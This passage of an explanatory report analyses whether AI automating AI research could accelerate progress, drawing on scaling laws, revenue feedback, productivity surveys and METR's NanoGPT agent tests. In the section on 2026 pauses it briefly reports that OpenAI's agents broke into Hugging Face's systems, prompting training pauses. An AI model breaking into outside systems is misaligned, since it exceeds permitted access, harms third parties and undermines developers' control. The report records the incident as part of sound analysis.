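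The acceleration could spread beyond checkable tasks in several ways. Skills a model learns on checkable problems, such as planning or noticing its own mistakes, might carry over to other work. Companies could collect data from AI systems doing ordinary jobs. AI could also find ways for models to learn from fewer examples. Researchers can measure how many examples a model needs, so automated research could pursue this goal even if it were only good at checkable tasks. Success would help most in fields where data is scarce.

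Kokotajlo thinks two of the more plausible weaknesses of current AI are in learning from few examples and learning continually on the job. He expects that automated research would soon overcome them, but he also thinks AI might automate most AI research before it does. If he is right, an acceleration could begin narrowly and spread later.

Research taste may determine whether an acceleration can stay confined to AI research. Some research choices are easy to check because a small experiment gives an answer within hours. Others show results only after months and several failed attempts, much like decisions in business or government. If AI can sustain the self-improvement loop with the first kind of choice, the acceleration could stay narrow for a long time. If it also needs the second, AI would first have to become good at judgements that are hard to check, and by then it would probably be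 useful far beyond AI research.

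## Returns to buying more computing power, and feedback from revenue

AI that is useful outside research also earns money, which its developer can spend on chips. Models of a software intelligence explosion usually leave out this feedback because they hold the stock of chips fixed, but AI companies have bought several times more computing power each year. Whether they keep doing so depends on how much capability the extra chips bring and how much customers will pay for it.

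### Scaling laws

Researchers describe the benefits of more compute with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from the resources used to train it. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls by about 11 per cent each time training compute rises tenfold. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the balance between model size and training data. Their formula, known as Chinchilla, remains the basic model, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In this formula, part of the error never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the rest. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily after pretraining, but they have published little about how it improves with scale.

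These laws imply diminishing returns. A laboratory that moves from a $10 million training run to a $100 million one spends an extra $90 million to remove 30 per cent of the avoidable error. Removing 30 per cent of what remains costs another $900 million.

But customers don't pay for lower prediction error. To work out whether more compute is worth buying, we need to know how much it improves capability, and how much revenue that improvement brings in.

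### The line between the ECI and compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the scale to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method uses no information about compute, yet estimated capability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

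Cunningham and colleagues estimate the slope of this line at about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute. A tenfold increase is 2.3 natural-log units, so

6.5 × 2.3 ≈ 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute

Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so 15 points is about a year of recent progress.

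Each further 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on the scale, as it does with Elo ratings in chess. On any one benchmark, a fixed gain in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, so the odds rise as a power of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses another scale, METR's time horizon, and estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, a large gain but much less than proportional. A company deciding what to buy can avoid this dependence on scale by measuring both the cost and the earnings in dollars.

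### What the slope cannot separate

The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing different models. Models with more training compute tend to be newer and to have better algorithms, better data and more post-training. A regression on compute alone therefore attributes some of the effects of these other improvements to compute.

Comparing models within a family removes much of the problem, because the developer trains them all with the same methods and data and changes mainly their size. Ho and colleagues did this for three families of Meta's LLaMA models. On their scale, which differs from the ECI, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. The most capable models had been improving by about 0.69 a year since spring 2024, so ten times the compute was worth about seven months of progress, or roughly 8 ECI points. The slope of 6.5 gives 13 months, or roughly 15 points.

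This rough conversion relies on only twelve models, but it suggests that about half of the 6.5 slope may reflect improvements other than compute. The split also affects estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers credit algorithms with the gains that compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. Across the three families, the estimates range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

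Reasoning models complicate this further, because they can also improve their answers by computing for longer on each question. Epoch AI finds that models without this ability have advanced by only 6 points a year. A regression on training compute can't show how much of the difference comes from the new method and how much from larger training runs. The slope is least certain for models released since 2024, which matter most here, because outsiders have little data on their training compute.

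### The economic stopping point

A company reaches its economic stopping point when the next increase in compute would cost more than the company expects it to earn. This can happen even when there is no technical reason to stop, because the straight line continues and every tenfold increase in compute still adds the usual number of points.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $5 billion over its lifetime, after the cost of running it for customers. Training a model with ten times the compute costs $9 billion more, and a second tenfold increase costs another $90 billion. If each tenfold increase adds 15 ECI points, whether it pays for itself depends on how much those 15 points raise the model's earnings.

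| Effect of 15 points on earnings | Extra earnings from spending $10 billion instead of $1 billion | Extra earnings from spending $100 billion instead of $10 billion | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $45 billion | $450 billion | none |
| 3.2-fold | $11 billion | $34 billion | about $6 billion |
| 2-fold | $5 billion | $10 billion | about $2 billion |

With a 3.2-fold effect, raising compute spending from $1 billion to $10 billion pays for itself overall, but each extra dollar beyond about $6 billion earns less than a dollar.

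In general, whether a company should keep buying compute depends on the elasticity of its earnings with respect to compute, which is 1 in the top row, 0.5 in the middle row and 0.3 in the bottom row. If this elasticity stays below 1, buying more compute always becomes unprofitable at some point. If it is 1 or more, a company whose first model is profitable has no financial reason to stop.

Cheaper chips increase the amount of compute worth buying. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price of compute makes it worth buying four times as much, so the company doubles its spending. Compute could therefore keep growing for a long time despite diminishing returns, as long as its price kept falling.

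### Whether revenue keeps up with compute

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of the anchors for its 2026 forecasts. Suppose the link between capability and revenue is strong, with revenue rising tenfold for every 15 ECI points. With a slope of 6.5, a tenfold increase in compute also adds 15 points, so revenue grows in step with compute and the growth has no stopping point.

This calculation combines two correlations, and neither shows what would happen if a company bought ten times as many chips and changed nothing else. With the within-family figure of 8 points and the same link between capability and revenue, ten times the compute increases revenue only 3.4-fold, and there is again a stopping point.

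The link between the ECI and revenue also looks weaker for the industry as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though Anthropic is an exception. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, revenue grows about 3.2-fold per 15 points, as in the middle row of the table.

Even that estimate may be too high, because existing models gain customers over time. If their spread alone would have doubled revenue in a year, better models account for only a 1.5-fold increase. Fifteen points would then multiply revenue by slightly more than 1.5, which is below the bottom row of the table.

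Revenue also depends on how much of a model's value its developer can charge for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that American consumers got $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up 54 per cent from the year before. Most of the tools were free or nearly free. Companies that found ways to charge for more of this value could afford larger training runs.

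One reader of the AI Futures Project's update commented that competition between laboratories with similar models could keep revenue low even if capability rose very far. Another pointed out that some 2026 revenue came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers financed their own customers, so it might not reflect lasting demand. Neither gave figures, but both concerns are reasonable.

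Current revenue doesn't set a firm limit on spending either. AI companies get much of their money from investors, who pay for expected future earnings. Companies will spend past the true stopping point for a while if investors are too optimistic, and may have to stop short of it if investors lose confidence.

### How revenue feeds back into capability

Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for chips that help make still better models. In this economic feedback loop, spending on chips depends on AI progress rather than being an outside input.

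Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their condition for acceleration. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if

algorithmic loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

The algorithmic loop is AI's own contribution to finding better algorithms, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Training compute and data raise capability directly, while research compute raises it by speeding up the search for algorithms.

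Growth accelerates if the contributions from all the feedback loops add up to more than 1, and slows if they add up to less. Suppose the algorithmic loop contributes 0.5. If a gain of 15 ECI points doubles revenue, spending on training compute contributes another 0.3 and research compute might add 0.12, for a total of 0.92, so growth slows. If the same gain raises revenue 3.2-fold, these two contributions rise to 0.5 and 0.2, the total is 1.2, and growth accelerates. If it raises revenue tenfold, spending on training compute alone reaches the threshold of 1.

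The condition assumes that a company with 1 per cent more revenue adds chips and data 1 per cent faster. That may be true of one company, which can usually buy more chips without raising their price much, but it is less likely for the whole industry, because chipmakers have to build factories and utilities have to supply more power. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the algorithmic one.

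### Explosive growth in a network of technologies

Davidson and colleagues' network model combines this economic loop with feedback between areas of research. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips would then speed up software research.

Their condition for explosive growth uses a table of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage increase in one technology's yearly improvement when that technology or another is 1 per cent more advanced. The table's dominant eigenvalue is a single number that measures the combined strength of all the loops. Growth accelerates if it is above 1.

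Suppose that 1 per cent better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.7 per cent and in chips by 0.4 per cent, and that 1 per cent better chips raise the improvement in software by 0.5 per cent and in chips by 0.6 per cent. Neither technology could accelerate alone, because 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1. Together they accelerate, because the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers is 1.1, which is above 1. If each helped the other only half as much, the eigenvalue would be about 0.88 and growth would slow.

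In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Even 5 per cent automation can matter in a field with high returns to research. The returns ratio r for computer chips is nearly 5, so if a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises chip research effort by 0.05 per cent, the loop through chips has a strength of about 5 × 0.05, or 0.25. Chip research would need a strength of 1 to accelerate alone, but if software research is already near that threshold, it needs less than an additional 0.25 to reach it.

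The six-year result depends on some demanding assumptions. It assumes that software research is fully automated, without estimating when that will happen. It also requires that returns to research stay high as technology advances far beyond the range in which they have been measured, and that some of the extra output goes into research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, so the speed of automation is another assumption.

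A literal singularity also requires rounds of improvement to keep getting shorter without limit. New chip factories take years to build, so the hardware loop is unlikely to meet this condition. The simulation suggests that loops too weak to cause acceleration alone can cause it together, but it is weaker evidence for any particular date.

### Limits on the growth of compute

Spending on compute can't triple every year for long. If the industry spent $500 billion in one year and tripled its spending annually, its yearly spending would reach about $40 trillion after four years, more than US GDP, and about $120 trillion after five, roughly the GDP of the whole world. The economist Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors, describes this limit as running out of GDP.

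AI could postpone the limit by making the economy grow faster, but so far there is little sign of this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, their forecast implies about 0.3 per cent more output for each 15-point rise, compared with a 3.2-fold rise in AI companies' revenue.

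Executives may be underestimating AI, but the difference is enormous. The feedback from revenue looks strong for AI companies because they are taking a growing share of the money that customers and investors already have. This can continue while the share is small, but for the feedback to last much longer, AI would have to enlarge the economy.

Electricity and local politics could slow compute growth before a lack of money does. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. That is a small part of the industry's investment, so the expansion has continued, but delays matter more when companies are trying to multiply their capacity every year.

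### What a compute slowdown would do to capability

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and that experimental compute drives progress in efficiency. In their model, slower compute growth therefore slows both the growth of training runs and the arrival of better algorithms.

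Their estimates imply roughly this relation:

growth rate of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth rate of training compute + 0.95 × growth rate of experimental compute)

If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold. If they only double each year, which is half as many doublings, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold. When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers whose numbers keep growing as before, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

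Under OpenAI's 2025 plans for computing spending up to 2030, growth slows from about 2028. In one projection based on those plans, AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than on the existing trend. If AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. The gains showed some signs of shrinking at the largest scales. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

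The forecast dates are now of limited use. They extrapolate from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. OpenAI's spending plans may also have changed since 2025. The model also assumes that only compute produces better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. It can be used to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress if compute is the main constraint, but not to test whether it is.

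Ho and colleagues get a milder result by holding only training compute fixed. They estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5) to capability each year on their scale, compared with 0.55 when compute also grows. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at their past rate, which they might not do if laboratories also stopped expanding their experiments. The effect of slower compute growth therefore depends largely on whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute for experiments or could continue with more and better AI researchers.

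### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give another reason to expect a gradual process. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's economic effects depend on how fast people and organizations can adopt it, which is much more slowly than laboratories improve it. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work to suit them.

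Slow adoption would weaken the economic loop in the short run and lengthen each round. If a hospital takes four years to change how it works after a model becomes good enough, the developer waits four years for much of the revenue. Investors can fund the developer in the meantime, but only if they believe the customers will eventually come. The executives' survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, since few firms had seen any effect on productivity after three years.

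AI companies' rapid revenue growth shows that some customers adopt AI much faster than others. A programmer can start using a better model on the day it comes out, without waiting for an employer to reorganize. Revenue from a few such uses could pay for a lot of compute even if most of the economy changed slowly, though it could not keep tripling forever.

The argument applies much less to a software intelligence explosion, in which a laboratory can use its own AI without waiting for others to adopt it. But if automated research runs short of chips, the laboratory will need money to buy more. How quickly hospitals, factories and offices find uses for AI would then affect how quickly the laboratory could improve its AI.

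## How strong the feedback is in AI laboratories today

An AI laboratory can use a better model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. The strength of this feedback depends on how much extra research each gain in capability makes possible. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large this effect would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, and compared it with what Anthropic's engineers reported. By their figures, the feedback was a little over half as strong as required.

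### The calibration

They treat the loop as three links. Progress accelerates if

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the returns ratio r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last link they use the slope of 6.5, which assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in training compute. The middle link then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. (Compounded exactly, the figure is nearer 17 per cent, a difference that hardly matters given how rough the inputs are.)

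Suppose efficiency rises 2.7-fold, which adds 6.5 points to the ECI. With r at 1, a laboratory then needs 2.7 times as much research effort to keep up its pace, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. At the threshold, the 6.5-point gain increases research effort by exactly that factor. If each point adds only 9 per cent to research effort, the total rises only 1.8-fold, and progress slows unless the laboratory hires people or buys chips.

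The figure of 9 per cent is calculated from Anthropic's data. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the model's technical report, published in April 2026), engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain.

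This conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and the loop would already pass it. The break-even value is about 1.8, which corresponds to efficiency growing sevenfold a year while effort triples. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, so some put r above break-even and others put it below.

The threshold also depends on the slope, which comparisons within model families suggest may be only about half as steep. That would raise the threshold to 29 per cent if r stayed at 1. But if compute explains less of the past gain in capability, algorithms must explain more. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, r rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls back to about 18 per cent.

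### Why a fourfold gain is probably too high

Engineers find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers when surveying engineers about this. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made software engineers less productive.

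Other estimates are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess that AI help was worth as much as having Anthropic's staff work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It adds that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question seem to put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

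Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the gain is nevertheless more than twofold. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. The extra code is probably worth less per line than what they would have written anyway, because easier coding makes it worthwhile to write programs nobody would have bothered with. Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled productivity.

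The table shows what each figure would mean if it built up over the same 16 ECI points. A loop strength above 1 means acceleration.

| Gain in productivity | Rise per ECI point | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold (Redwood Research) | 2.8% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 2-fold (Kwa's minimum) | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's survey) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.13 |

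Even these loop strengths are probably too high, because they are calculated as if research effort rose as much as people's productivity, when research also needs experiments. If labour has a third of the weight, as laboratories' spending suggests, making people four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3 per cent per ECI point, which is below the threshold even if r is 2.

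The calculation also combines the engineers' survey answers about Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8's 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With r at 1, a fourfold gain would reach the threshold only if Mythos Preview's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about 9 points or less.

In a staff note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They also say that the evidence for bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. But correcting the errors in the productivity figure would mostly make the estimated feedback weaker, so the argument that acceleration has already begun depends on a high r or a recent rise in the return.

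### Whether the return is rising

A sharp recent rise might not show up in an average over 16 points. Suppose AI made engineers 1.5 times as productive after the first 12 points and four times as productive after all 16. Each of the last four points would have raised productivity by 28 per cent, well above the threshold, although the average would still be 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

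They also offer a second way to estimate the return, which suggests why it might rise. A laboratory can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by using a more capable one. Research on this trade-off implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The return to capability is then

rise in research effort per ECI point = (0.15 to 0.3) × share of research spending that goes on running AI workers

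If running AI workers takes up 10 per cent of the research budget, each ECI point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. For each point to add 15 per cent, AI workers would have to take up half of the budget if the 3 per cent figure is right, and all of it if the 1.5 per cent figure is right. If r is 2, a quarter to a half of the budget would be enough.

This estimate of the trade-off comes from a 2023 study and is a ratio of results from different tasks and models, so it may not hold for 2026 agents. The formula still identifies a useful quantity to watch. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding must have raised the return, but nobody outside the company knows whether the share rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

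### What agents achieve by themselves

Surveys describe people working with AI, but in its July test on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR (2026) measured agents working without people. It summarised each agent's results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human researcher make equal progress in improving an algorithm. The agent usually gets further at smaller budgets, and the human at larger ones.

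The speedrun's volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR put the human cost of each 1 per cent improvement at roughly $2,500, based on about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. It drew the hours from an AI model's estimates and from interviews with two leading contributors, who said six improvements worth 9.8 per cent had taken them about 140 hours.

Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026, a training run of about 86 seconds. Each agent had 32 graphics chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. METR reran the agents' solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of changes will get some lucky results.

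The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no real improvements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster. METR estimates the value of all human work on the speedrun at roughly $250,000, so even the best agent's contribution was small.

The project's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the two models' ideas were good enough to adopt, though these ideas accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the gain in speed. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He would have rejected others, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, because they were tuned too closely to this one test. Many of the agents' attempts were small adjustments to settings, which are less likely to help with other models.

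The horizons are sensitive to the cost of human work. If people needed $10,000 for each 1 per cent improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if they needed only $1,000, it would be $120. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most runs' costs, and the agents ran them wastefully. METR thinks a better setup would reach the same result more cheaply but probably wouldn't raise the maximum speed-up. The test also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how laboratories do most of their research.

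As human volunteers halved the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the effort needed for each further 1 per cent reduction barely changed. Taken literally, this means that β in the growth equation, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, was close to zero, which would make r very large. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates of human effort are weak, and they leave out work by outside researchers whose ideas the volunteers borrowed. Still, the agents ran out of improvements because of their own limits, since people working on the same problem had not run out.

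### Low-hanging apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, had already proposed an explanation for this pattern. Improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent is a short robot that picks quickly but can't reach the upper branches. A person picks more slowly and can reach them all. If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

share of apples left = h × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

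Here e is about 2.718, and effort means money spent multiplied by the picker's speed. The first term represents the apples on the low branches, which both can pick, while only people can reduce the second term.

Suppose 30 per cent of the apples are within reach. For every $100,000 spent, a human picks at a speed of 1 and an agent at a speed of 10.

| Budget | Apples an agent picks alone | Apples a human picks alone |
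|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $20,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $40,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $100,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is about $34,000. Spending another $34,000 on the agent adds only one percentage point, because it has already found most of the easy improvements. An agent can therefore achieve as much as a person would with a given budget, even though two agents achieve far less than two people.

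The laboratory should spend only about $13,500 of the $34,000 on the agent, because beyond that the next dollar achieves more if it pays for human work. That $13,500 picks 22 per cent of the apples, which would have cost $25,000 in human work, so the laboratory saves $11,600. After that, people continue at the same proportional pace as before. In this model, each new generation of agents therefore produces a one-time jump, whereas Jones's equation with AI researchers gives a lasting change in speed.

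Cunningham and Shetty collected examples consistent with this. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11 per cent. Karpathy said the gains were real but not ground-breaking. Two AI-assisted entries in the speedrun improved the record by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, while Muon, a training method that a human contributor invented for the speedrun, improved it by 21 per cent. Developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon. As of April, METR (2026) counted four records by AI agents out of about 80. Cunningham and Shetty's rough guesses for the reach of agents in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work.

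The loop can still take off in this model, because a series of one-time jumps can add up to an acceleration. The apples are improvements, and the robot is the AI agent that finds them. Picking apples makes the next robot taller, so it can reach new apples. Progress becomes self-sustaining if the branches just above the robot's reach hold enough apples that each harvest adds more height than the last. Suppose 100 apples make the next robot 10 centimetres taller. If those 10 centimetres hold 120 new apples, the following robot gains 12 centimetres, and the steps keep growing. If they hold only 80, the steps shrink.

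Nobody has measured how many improvements to AI models are within reach of AI agents. Cunningham and Shetty expect many in work such as improving a model's instructions, where tests are cheap, and few in the design of large pretraining runs, where tests are expensive. The NanoGPT horizons rose from zero to a few thousand dollars between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, so agents can now find improvements that were previously out of their reach. The horizons don't measure how much a few thousand dollars of agent research improves the next model.

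### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that evidence from inside AI companies is needed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some of this evidence, but each of their headline figures measures something different.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | over 80% in May 2026 | share of the code added to Anthropic's programs that Claude wrote |
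| Anthropic, code per engineer | about 8-fold between 2024 and spring 2026 | lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| Anthropic, R&D Automation Index | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| OpenAI, research intern | target reached in September 2026 | whether AI can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days |

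The share of merged code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. If writing code takes up 40 per cent of an engineer's time and Claude does four-fifths of it with no effort from the engineer, the engineer saves 32 per cent of the working day and gets about 1.5 times as much done. Reviewing the extra code uses up some of the time saved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

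The R&D Automation Index covers more than code. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

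According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. An obvious weakness is that Anthropic's own model graded the company's use of Claude. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data. Those evaluators could check a sample of the grades.

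The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but productivity may have changed much less. If a quarter of the tasks were just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to AL4. Even if the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took people no time, while everything else took as long as before, the company would get 1.35 times as much done. The index is more useful for tracking how much human direction research still needs than for measuring productivity.

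In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern that works under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figures measure how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. OpenAI's own measurements show that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

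Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 comes closest to reporting the effect on progress itself. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with large productivity gains for individual engineers. As calculated above, making people four times as productive may raise research effort only 1.6-fold, which would speed up progress by less than a factor of two.

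### The trend in capability

If AI had greatly accelerated research, models should by now be improving faster, but their rate of improvement has held roughly steady. Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

That is close to what the calibration predicts without any acceleration. With a slope of 6.5, tripling efficiency each year adds about 7 points and increasing training compute four- to fivefold adds about 10, for a total of about 17. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew ninefold a year, the total would be about 24. A rise that large would be easy to notice, unless growth in training compute had slowed sharply at the same time.

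In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from the published record that no explosion is under way. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These tasks are closer to the feedback loop than most benchmarks, so a lack of progress on them is stronger evidence than a steady ECI. His reading is consistent with the small gains on NanoGPT, though newer models also do better than older ones on that test.

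Both kinds of evidence lag behind current research. A model released in September 2026 depends on research and training from the months before, when Claude led much less of Anthropic's work than it did in August. METR likewise notes that capability scores in general show an acceleration only once its results are built into a finished model. The steady trend is therefore good evidence that feedback was not strong enough to dominate progress through early 2026, but weak evidence about the second half of the year.

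### The pauses of 2026

Safety problems then interrupted this record, as OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In late September, after another incident, it announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

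More interruptions may follow. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily the same week OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic expects its automation figures to change if laboratories agree on a slowdown.

A pause can distort the trend in both directions. Suppose the ECI would have risen by 14 points in each of two years, and a pause delays two months of progress from the first year to the second. The index then rises by 11.7 points in the first year and 16.3 in the second. Progress appears to speed up by 40 per cent, although the feedback has not changed. If a laboratory keeps its best model unreleased, the public index also falls behind what its own researchers are using.

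OpenAI's September pause could show how much its most capable agents had been contributing to research, if the company recorded how much researchers' output fell when they lost access to them. But training stopped too, so OpenAI would have to look at work that didn't depend on new training runs, such as analysing old results or making existing models run faster.

### What laboratories could publish

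Cunningham and colleagues end up with almost no direct evidence for the link that matters most, the research effort that each gain in capability adds. They list data that companies could release without giving away their methods:

- **Training compute for models since 2024.** This would narrow the range for efficiency growth, and with it the range for r. Growth of threefold a year and growth of tenfold a year put the loop on different sides of the threshold if the fourfold gain is right.
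- **Spending on staff, experiments, AI workers and data, year by year.** The share that goes on AI workers would give a second estimate of the return to capability. Total spending would also help, together with an index of the prices laboratories pay.
- **Efficiency gains at several scales of training.** These would show whether better algorithms really raise capability as much as more compute does.
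- **Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems, at a range of budgets.** This would extend the NanoGPT test to the research that produces leading models.

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that randomly gives researchers either a new model or its predecessor. Most existing studies compare work done with AI to work done without it, so they can't show what one more ECI point adds. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so the experiment would test whether researchers with the newer model get 15 per cent more done.

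A large laboratory could run such a trial. If most tasks take within a factor of about three of the typical time, distinguishing a 15 per cent gain from no gain would require roughly 800 tasks in each group, and distinguishing it from a 9 per cent gain would require about 5,500. Anthropic classified 15,000 tasks from a single month to build its index. The trial would also have to count the experiments each group ran, because a researcher who finishes sooner by using twice as many chips hasn't made research cheaper.
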